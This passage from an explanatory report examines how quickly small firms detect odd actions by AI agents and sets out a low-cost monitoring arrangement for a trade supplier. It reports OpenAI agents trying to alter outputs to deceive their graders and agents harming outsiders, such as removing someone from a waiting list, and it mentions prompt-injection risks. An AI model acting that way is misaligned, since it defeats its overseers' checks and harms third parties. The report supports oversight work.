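Security companies have for years measured a similar delay for human attackers, called dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder is in a victim's systems before someone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations that Google's security company Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Victim organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

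Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher describes 90-day log retention as standard. A victim who kept logs for that long and then discovered such an intruder would have lost the records of roughly the first 310 days, including the break-in.

By these standards, the nine days between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in it were fairly short, while the 69 days since the first message were long. The comparison is loose, because an intruder's dwell time starts when they enter the system, whereas an agent is supposed to be there and someone has to judge which of its acts was the first odd one. Moving the starting point from 12 May to 20 April would add 22 days to OpenAI's delay.

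Human intruders also usually try to hide. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to deceive the programs that graded them, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. It saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent's odd behaviour may therefore be easier to find than an intruder's once somebody looks. But people have less reason to look, because the agent acts from an account that everyone expects to be active.

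The samples differ as well. Mandiant's figures come from hundreds of thousands of hours of investigations, while the agent cases are a handful that became news, mostly from one company that was testing unusually capable models. Neither set includes undiscovered acts, so both probably understate the true delays. Medians and means are also not directly comparable. In the example of weekly reviews with r = 0.5, the mean delay is 10.5 days but the median is seven.

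### Which acts surface quickly

When an agent breaks something people are using, they usually notice within minutes or hours. If the trade supplier's agent deleted the price list, the first employee to prepare a quotation would notice. This takes no effort from the operator, but it happens only after the damage is done. An act that breaks nothing can be noticed as quickly only if a detector covers it and the alert reaches someone who is available and has the authority to stop the agent.

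Without an alert, odd behaviour that breaks nothing usually goes unnoticed until someone reviews the records, which can take weeks. Examples include misbooked charges, files in the wrong folder and access that an agent was never supposed to have. The delay depends on how often someone looks and whether that person knows what the entry should have been. If the reviewer doesn't know, the error can remain until someone else sees the accounts.

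When an act affects other people, the operator may notice it only when they complain. The operator often has a record of the act but no reason to search for it, because nothing in its own systems has gone wrong. If the office manager had paid the £18,400 to a fraudster, the trade supplier's accounts would have shown a settled invoice, and the first sign of trouble might have been a reminder from the valve manufacturer several weeks later. The manufacturer would have known whom to ask, but the gym customer whom another person's assistant removed from a waiting list would probably have assumed that the class was full.

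## Monitoring in small businesses

Nobody at the trade supplier has the job of checking what the agent does. The argument that many small businesses are in the same position has five premises:

1. Small firms now run agents.
2. The agents often act through a person's account.
3. The logs on small firms' software plans are limited, or nobody reads them.
4. Nobody has the task of checking what the agent did.
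5. Errors therefore come to light through customers, suppliers or the bank.

No published survey appears to have asked small firms that run agents about all three tasks: recording what the agents do, telling it apart from human work, and noticing when it is odd. The evidence comes mostly from surveys about cyber security or AI in general, and from vendors' descriptions of their products.

### How many small firms run agents

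The most reliable UK figures on AI adoption are in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them, and 45% said AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was 39% among medium-sized businesses and 45% among large ones.

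The survey's main results on AI do not separate micro businesses (up to nine employees) from small ones (10 to 49), such as the trade supplier. But according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, small organisations make up the overwhelming majority of UK businesses. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees must therefore be close to 21%, and probably slightly below it.

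American figures are much higher. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), produced with CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, covers 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that 87.3% of these businesses used AI. Among those with fewer than 50 employees, only 20% reported no AI use.

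Part of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. A business whose staff occasionally use ChatGPT could truthfully tell one interviewer that it uses AI and another that it has not adopted any AI tools. The American sample also includes companies with up to 1,000 employees. DSIT used random probability sampling and included the smallest businesses, so its figure is probably the better guide to a typical small firm, at least in the UK in late 2025.

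Neither survey counted agents. When Anthropic launched a package for small firms in May 2026, it said that they often used AI only through a chat window. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* describes 15 ready-made workflows that go beyond chat, including chasing invoices, planning payroll and closing the month's accounts. They work inside programs such as QuickBooks, PayPal, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. The package runs on Claude Cowork, which can carry out tasks across several applications and repeat them on a schedule (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

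According to Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, most owners who use the package run businesses with fewer than ten people, and many work alone. Small firms can therefore easily buy an agent that handles their accounts, and some have, but Anthropic does not say how many.

### Whose account the agent uses

Claude for Small Business reaches each program through an account that the customer connects. The agent can see only what that account can see, so an employee cannot use it to read files they don't have access to. An owner who connects their own QuickBooks account lets the agent see everything in the books that the owner can see. The agent's entries will also look like the owner's unless QuickBooks marks them as the agent's.

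The agent may leave even less trace in a browser. Claude Cowork can use a browser built into its desktop app or the user's own Chrome browser. In both cases, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the traffic comes from the user's computer and looks to website operators like traffic from that device.

These features make it easy for an agent to work under a person's name, but they don't show how often small firms allow this. The closest figure comes from the Aembit survey, in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a person's identity, but the survey probably included few firms of the trade supplier's size. A firm with no IT staff may well share logins more often, because connecting an existing account takes one click and is easier than creating a new one, which takes some thought and may require another subscription.

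### What a small firm can see

Logs for mail and documents can be fairly good even on inexpensive plans. The standard version of the Microsoft 365 audit log keeps entries for 180 days, and the premium version keeps them for up to a year. All three Microsoft 365 Business plans (Basic, Standard and Premium) include the standard version, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. At 180 days, each entry would remain available for about 25 weekly reviews. The main problem with these logs is probably that nobody reads them, rather than that they are limited.

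The records of the agent itself depend much more on the plan. Anthropic recommends its Pro plan for one person and its Team plan for a business with more than one. Several of the fuller records require Enterprise, its plan for larger organisations:

| Record of Claude's work | Plans for organisations | What it contains | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | Team, Enterprise | The user's sessions with the agent | Local sessions are stored on the user's own computer |
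| Stream of events | Team, Enterprise | Each tool call, with its name, duration and success or failure | The firm needs a separate program to collect the events |
| Audit log | Enterprise | Sign-ins, uploads, and chats created or deleted | Exports go back 180 days and omit the content of chats |
| Session transcripts | Enterprise | Prompts, responses and tool activity | Still in beta |

Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists no tool calls among the logged events, so the audit log would not have shown Monday's change of bank details. The transcripts could have shown it, but according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, they are available only to Enterprise customers.

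On the Team plan, the most promising record is the event stream. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream covers every tool call in a session once the customer connects a collector, a program that receives and stores the events. The trade supplier's outside IT firm could probably set one up, but an office manager is unlikely to. Without a collector, the manager would have to open the agent's past sessions one by one, and a session that ran on a colleague's computer would be available only on that computer.

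Because logging features differ between vendors and plans, the trade supplier should test its own software. The manager could ask the agent to rename a document and change the telephone number of a made-up supplier, then look for both changes in the logs. The same test works equally well in Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and an accounting package. It would show how soon an entry appears, whether it names the agent, and whether it includes the old and new values. The date of the oldest entry in the logs indicates roughly how long the firm can wait before checking them.

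### Who reads the logs

In DSIT's detailed survey results, 33% of businesses monitored users' activity (the summary gives 30%), and 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year. Overall, 48% did at least one of these, compared with 80% of medium-sized businesses and 91% of large ones. By the same reasoning as for AI adoption, the rate among firms with fewer than 50 employees must be slightly below 48%.

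A business can monitor its users without monitoring its agents. It might check which websites employees visit or run a tool that looks for intruders, but neither would flag a new account number entered by an authorized user. The figures also do not show whether anyone reads the results.

Many small firms outsource their security. Outside cyber-security providers serve 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones, but only 42% of large ones, which often have their own staff. Some firms told DSIT's interviewers that they valued providers who could monitor and act outside working hours. A provider would be well placed to notice someone signing in to the manager's account from another country. It would be less likely to notice that a valve manufacturer's bank details had changed, because it probably has no access to the firm's financial records and doesn't know its suppliers.

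Within a small business, the person responsible for security usually has another job. When DSIT asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for security, small businesses most often put forward a general office manager (26%). Only 3% of micro businesses put forward someone in an IT role. The trade supplier's office manager is therefore a typical person to be in charge of security, and the agent uses that manager's login.

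Fewer firms have made arrangements specifically for AI. Among UK businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had practices or processes to manage the security risks of AI, while 31% had no plans for any. In the American survey, 45.6% of businesses had formal guidelines on using AI. These guidelines often cover what employees may paste into a chatbot, so a firm could have them without ever checking what its agent did.

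*SMBs in the age of AI* (Stradling, 2026) reports that 22% of 2,210 small and medium-sized businesses had no specific security measures for AI applications. Among micro businesses, the figure was 44%. The research company IDC surveyed the businesses in eight countries for Sage, which sells accounting software to small businesses and has an interest in showing that they need safer software. The 44% may also partly reflect caution about adopting AI, because a firm that uses no AI has none to protect. Only 9% of micro businesses in the survey saw AI as a business opportunity.

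These surveys make it likely that many small firms have nobody assigned to watch an agent, but they do not measure this. A survey that did would have to ask each firm using an agent when the agent's work was last checked and by whom.

### How errors come to light

There is little direct evidence that small firms learn of their agents' errors from other people. In the gym booking described earlier, an outsider lost a place on a waiting list because of an agent's action. Outsiders made public several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI is not a small firm. There appears to be no survey of how small businesses discovered their agents' mistakes.

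Surveys of security breaches give a rough indication of how often businesses fail to notice a problem. Over the past year, 50.5% of the American businesses reported a confirmed or suspected incident, and 5.6% did not know whether they had suffered a breach. SecureWorld emphasises the combined figure of 56.1% that could not confirm a clean record, but most of those businesses had noticed something. The 5.6% also leaves out businesses that wrongly believed nothing had happened, which could be the most important group.

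In the UK, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack, compared with 69% of large ones. DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying and reporting attacks, perhaps because they have less sophisticated monitoring. Attackers may also target large firms more often.

American businesses that had suffered a breach were more likely to review their cyber risk monthly (31.5%) than those that had not (19.8%). SecureWorld concludes that firms tend to prepare only after something goes wrong. This conclusion is also uncertain, because frequent reviews may uncover breaches that other firms miss. Some of the businesses that reported no breach would then have had one without knowing it.

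### Large firms have a similar problem

In a survey of 75 chief information officers (CIOs) at large UK businesses, 23% said they could monitor all their AI agents in real time, while 92% said agents were already part of business-critical work (Salivio, 2026, *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents*). The Harris Poll conducted the survey between December 2025 and January 2026 for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Because the sample was small, the true figure for real-time monitoring could be anywhere from about 15% to 33%.

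Nobody appears to have asked small firms the same question, so it is unclear whether they do better or worse. The question would also be easier for many of them. A company with 300 agents has to answer no if there is even one it cannot monitor, whereas the trade supplier has only one agent to monitor. In the same survey, 84% of UK CIOs agreed that employees were creating agents and apps faster than IT teams could govern them. In a firm of twelve people, the manager can ask everyone what they have created.

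The difference may lie more in who does the monitoring once a firm decides to do it. A large firm probably has a security team for this, while the trade supplier would have to take time from somebody's existing job.

### Does a small firm need monitoring?

The owner or manager of a small firm may notice odd behaviour sooner than a large firm's security team, because they know the customers and suppliers personally. The office manager noticed the new bank details on Tuesday morning without an alert. Someone who has dealt with the valve manufacturer for ten years would find a sudden change of bank odd, while a security analyst would see only a valid entry by an authorised user.

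This advantage can be large. Suppose an owner looks at the agent's work once a week and recognises nine in ten odd acts, while a security team looks every day but recognises only one in five. By the formula for regular reviews, the average delay is 4.3 days for the owner and 4.5 days for the team. But the owner has to look at the right entries. The manager opened the valve manufacturer's record because a payment was due. The manager had no such reason to check the delivery charges that the agent books to the wrong cost code, and knowing the courier personally would not help.

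A small business may still need to monitor its agents even if the vendor already does. Anthropic tells Cowork users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, although it runs safety checks on every action Cowork takes in a browser and blocks some high-risk sites. It also uses classifiers to reduce the risk of hidden instructions in web pages or documents taking control of the agent.

A vendor's checks would be most useful if the letter from the valve manufacturer contained hidden instructions for the agent to forward the firm's mail. They would be much less likely to detect a fraud that looks like ordinary business, such as a letter with the manufacturer's logo and a new account number.

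A small firm also has fewer agents and less money at risk. DSIT's figures partly support this. The median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and only 5% of cases at micro and small businesses cost more than £4,000. Few of these cases probably involved agents, but if a typical incident costs nothing, an expensive monitoring system would be hard to justify.

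The rare large loss matters more to the trade supplier. Among businesses that lost money to a fraud resulting from a cyber attack, the median loss was £500, and one in ten lost £15,000 or more. A payment of £18,400 to a fraudster would be in that top tenth. If the firm makes 5p profit on each pound of sales, it would need £368,000 of extra sales to recover the money. This justifies a few cheap precautions against large losses.

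### An arrangement the trade supplier could run

The firm could start by giving the agent its own user account in the mail system and the accounting package, so that the logs show which changes it made. The account should have permission to enter invoices and edit suppliers, but not to make payments or clear logs. If the firm used Claude for Small Business, the manager would connect this account instead of their own, which would also limit what the agent can see. The owner would need to turn off the agent's browser tools or make sure the browser is signed in as the agent, because otherwise the agent could work through the manager's open session.

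Three kinds of event would send a text message to the manager at once:

| Event | Expected alerts per week | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes or approves a payment | 0 | Stop the agent and call the bank |
| Anyone changes a supplier's bank details | 0.6 | Phone the supplier on a number the firm already had |
| The agent deletes files or records | 4 | Check what it deleted |

The 0.6 alerts a week come from the firm's 30 changes of bank details a year, spread over 50 working weeks. There are four deletion alerts a week if the agent clears out old files on four days and each clear-out produces one alert, however many files it includes. The total is just under five alerts a week. The general detector with a 2% false-positive rate would have sent about 40 false ones.

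The rule for bank details covers everyone because a thief might use the manager's login. The rule for deletions covers only the agent because employees would soon ignore messages about their own routine deletions. All three rules should run in the accounting package or the document system if those programs allow it, so that they don't depend on the agent's software working correctly. If a program can't run them, the outside IT provider may be able to add an alert based on the program's log.

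The messages should not go to the office mailbox, because the agent reads and files the mail there and could file an alert about its own actions before anyone saw it. A second person, such as the director, should also receive them so that someone sees them when the manager is on holiday.

Asking for approval before each action would be safer than sending an alert afterwards, but it would take more of the manager's time. On Anthropic's Team plan, members must approve connected tools that can change data for each new task, unless the owner turns this requirement off. If each of the trade supplier's 80 daily runs counted as a task and needed such a tool, the manager would get 80 requests a day and would probably stop reading them. Approval for one task might also be too broad, since a manager who lets the agent use a tool to correct a supplier's address has presumably let it use the same tool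 to change the account number. Anthropic is also introducing a mode that approves actions automatically as the default for new tasks on Team plans, so the owner should check both settings.

### The weekly review

Alerts cover only the three kinds of event, so the manager would also spend 15 minutes every Friday reviewing the rest. The agent performs about 2,000 actions a week. At 30 seconds each, the manager could read only 30 of them, or 1.5%, so the manager should not spend all of the time reading individual entries.

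The manager could use the first few minutes to count the agent's log entries. If there are normally about 2,000 a week and this week there are 600, either the agent had little to do or the log is incomplete. The manager could then compare the week's spending under each cost code with an ordinary week's, which might show that the firm had apparently paid nothing for deliveries. The manager would then have about eight minutes left to check 16 actions chosen at random.

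The totals matter more than the sample for catching the misbooked delivery charges. The agent makes 30 of these errors a week, so a random sample of 16 actions has about a 21% chance of including one. A manager who relied on the sample and always recognised the error would take 29 days on average to find it. The average would fall to 10.5 days if checking the totals as well raised the weekly chance of finding the error to 50%.

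Responding to alerts would take about seven minutes a week, allowing five minutes for each call to a supplier and one minute for each deletion. Including the review, the manager would spend about 22 minutes a week, or 18 hours a year. If the manager read every action instead, the reading would add up to 18 hours in less than six working days.

### Expected delays

The benefit depends on the kind of error. The estimates below assume that the manager reads text messages within an hour during the working day. They also assume that, without the arrangement, the firm checks its cost codes only when the accountant prepares quarterly figures, and that each quarterly or weekly check has a 50% chance of revealing the misbooked charges.

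| Error | Delay if nobody checks | Delay with the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's bank details in a supplier's record | Several weeks, until the supplier asks for its money | Up to an hour |
| The price list deleted | Until someone next prepares a quotation, perhaps a few hours | Up to an hour |
| Delivery charges under the wrong cost code | 137 days on average | 10.5 days on average |
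| One email promising a discount the firm does not offer | Until the customer claims the discount | Usually the same |

The manager would have received the message about the valve manufacturer at 16:12 on Monday and probably read it by 17:12. That would have left time to hold the payment and phone the manufacturer on Tuesday morning.

The weekly review cuts the delay for the delivery charges by a factor of 13, because there are 13 weeks in a quarter. At £75 a day, about £560 would be under the wrong code after 10.5 days, compared with about £7,300 after 137. The main benefits are that the accountant spends less time correcting entries and the business has accurate figures during the year.

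If the agent deletes the price list, an alert saves little time, because an employee would soon notice that it was gone. Alerts help more with records that people seldom open. If the agent deleted last year's warranty certificates, the staff might not look for them until a customer's boiler failed.

### What the arrangement would miss

The firm would miss most one-off mistakes in emails. The agent sends about 200 replies a week, but a random sample of 16 actions would include only one or two of them on average. The firm would usually learn of a wrong discount, a missed complaint or a message to the wrong customer only when somebody outside it objected. The trade supplier could have the agent save replies about prices as drafts, but employees would then have to read and send them.

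A phone call does not prevent every fraud. The fraudster might have sent a letter a month earlier giving a new telephone number for the supplier. If the agent entered that number in the supplier's record, the manager might find it there and call the fraudster. The firm could keep its main suppliers' numbers in a separate list that the agent cannot edit, or take the number from an old invoice.

The manager would also miss errors that look correct to the manager, possibly including the delivery charges. The accountant could catch some of these by doing one of the weekly reviews each quarter, probably at some extra cost.

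Actions in other organisations' systems are the hardest to monitor. If a trade supplier's agent orders valves through the manufacturer's website and cancels another customer's reservation to get them, the supplier's logs may contain only the order. The manager could find the cancellation in a detailed enough history of the agent's session, but would need a reason to look.

An undeclared agent would also avoid much of this monitoring. If an employee installed a browser assistant under their own login, the alert for bank details would still work because it covers everyone, but the alerts for payments and deletions would not, because they apply only to the declared agent's account.

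### Comparison with the May 2026 guidance

The joint guidance on agents that Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries published in May 2026 asks for much more than this. Its authors wrote it mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. Many small firms will never see it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is one of the co-authors, and only 1% of the businesses in DSIT's survey named the centre when asked where they got security information. Even so, the guidance is a useful standard for judging the trade supplier's arrangement:

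| Recommendation | The trade supplier's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks | Mostly met, but the agent can change bank details |
| Give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates | Partly met by a separate user account |
| Give the agent only the access its task requires | Largely met, since it cannot make payments |
| Require a person's approval before high-impact actions | Met for payments but not for bank details or deletions |
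| Prevent agents from changing logs | Met if the accounting package allows it |
| Monitor all of the agent's operations, including its internal processes | Not met |
| Use several independent monitoring systems | Not met |

Continuous monitoring of everything is the least realistic of these for a firm of twelve people. Someone would have to choose the software, set it up and deal with its alerts, and the firm's agent does mostly routine work. For errors the firm can reverse, a weekly review is a reasonable substitute. The trade supplier would fall short more seriously on bank details, because a single wrong entry could cost £18,400 and the alert arrives only after the change.

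The firm could easily correct this by removing the agent's permission to change bank details. The agent would still read the supplier's letter and prepare the change, but the manager would phone the supplier and type in the new number. This would happen about 30 times a year, out of roughly 100,000 actions by the agent. The manager would be making the phone call anyway, so typing in the number would add perhaps a minute each time, or half an hour a year. Any change of bank details by the agent's account would then be a clear sign that something was wrong.

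The guidance also recommends introducing agents gradually. The trade supplier could begin by letting the agent file documents and draft replies. After a month of reviews with few mistakes, the supplier could also let it send routine messages. If a later review found a serious problem, the manager could withdraw that permission without stopping the agent's other work.

The agencies suggest that organisations consider whether they need some repetitive tasks at all. The trade supplier's agent deletes old files four days a week, which causes most of the expected alerts and could destroy something the firm needs. If the agent instead moved them to an archive folder that an employee emptied once a year, the manager would receive fewer than one alert a week.
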